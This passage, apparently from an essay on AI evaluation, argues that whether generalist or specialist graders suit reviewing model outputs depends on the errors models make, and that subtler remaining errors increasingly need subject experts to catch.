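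Whether generalists or specialists are the better choice therefore depends on the kinds of errors a model makes, which change as models improve. Recent models rarely contradict themselves within a paragraph or ignore half of a question, so a growing share of their remaining errors probably requires subject knowledge to detect. A specialist can write known errors of this kind into a rubric for a generalist to check, but catching errors that nobody anticipated still requires a grader who knows the subject.
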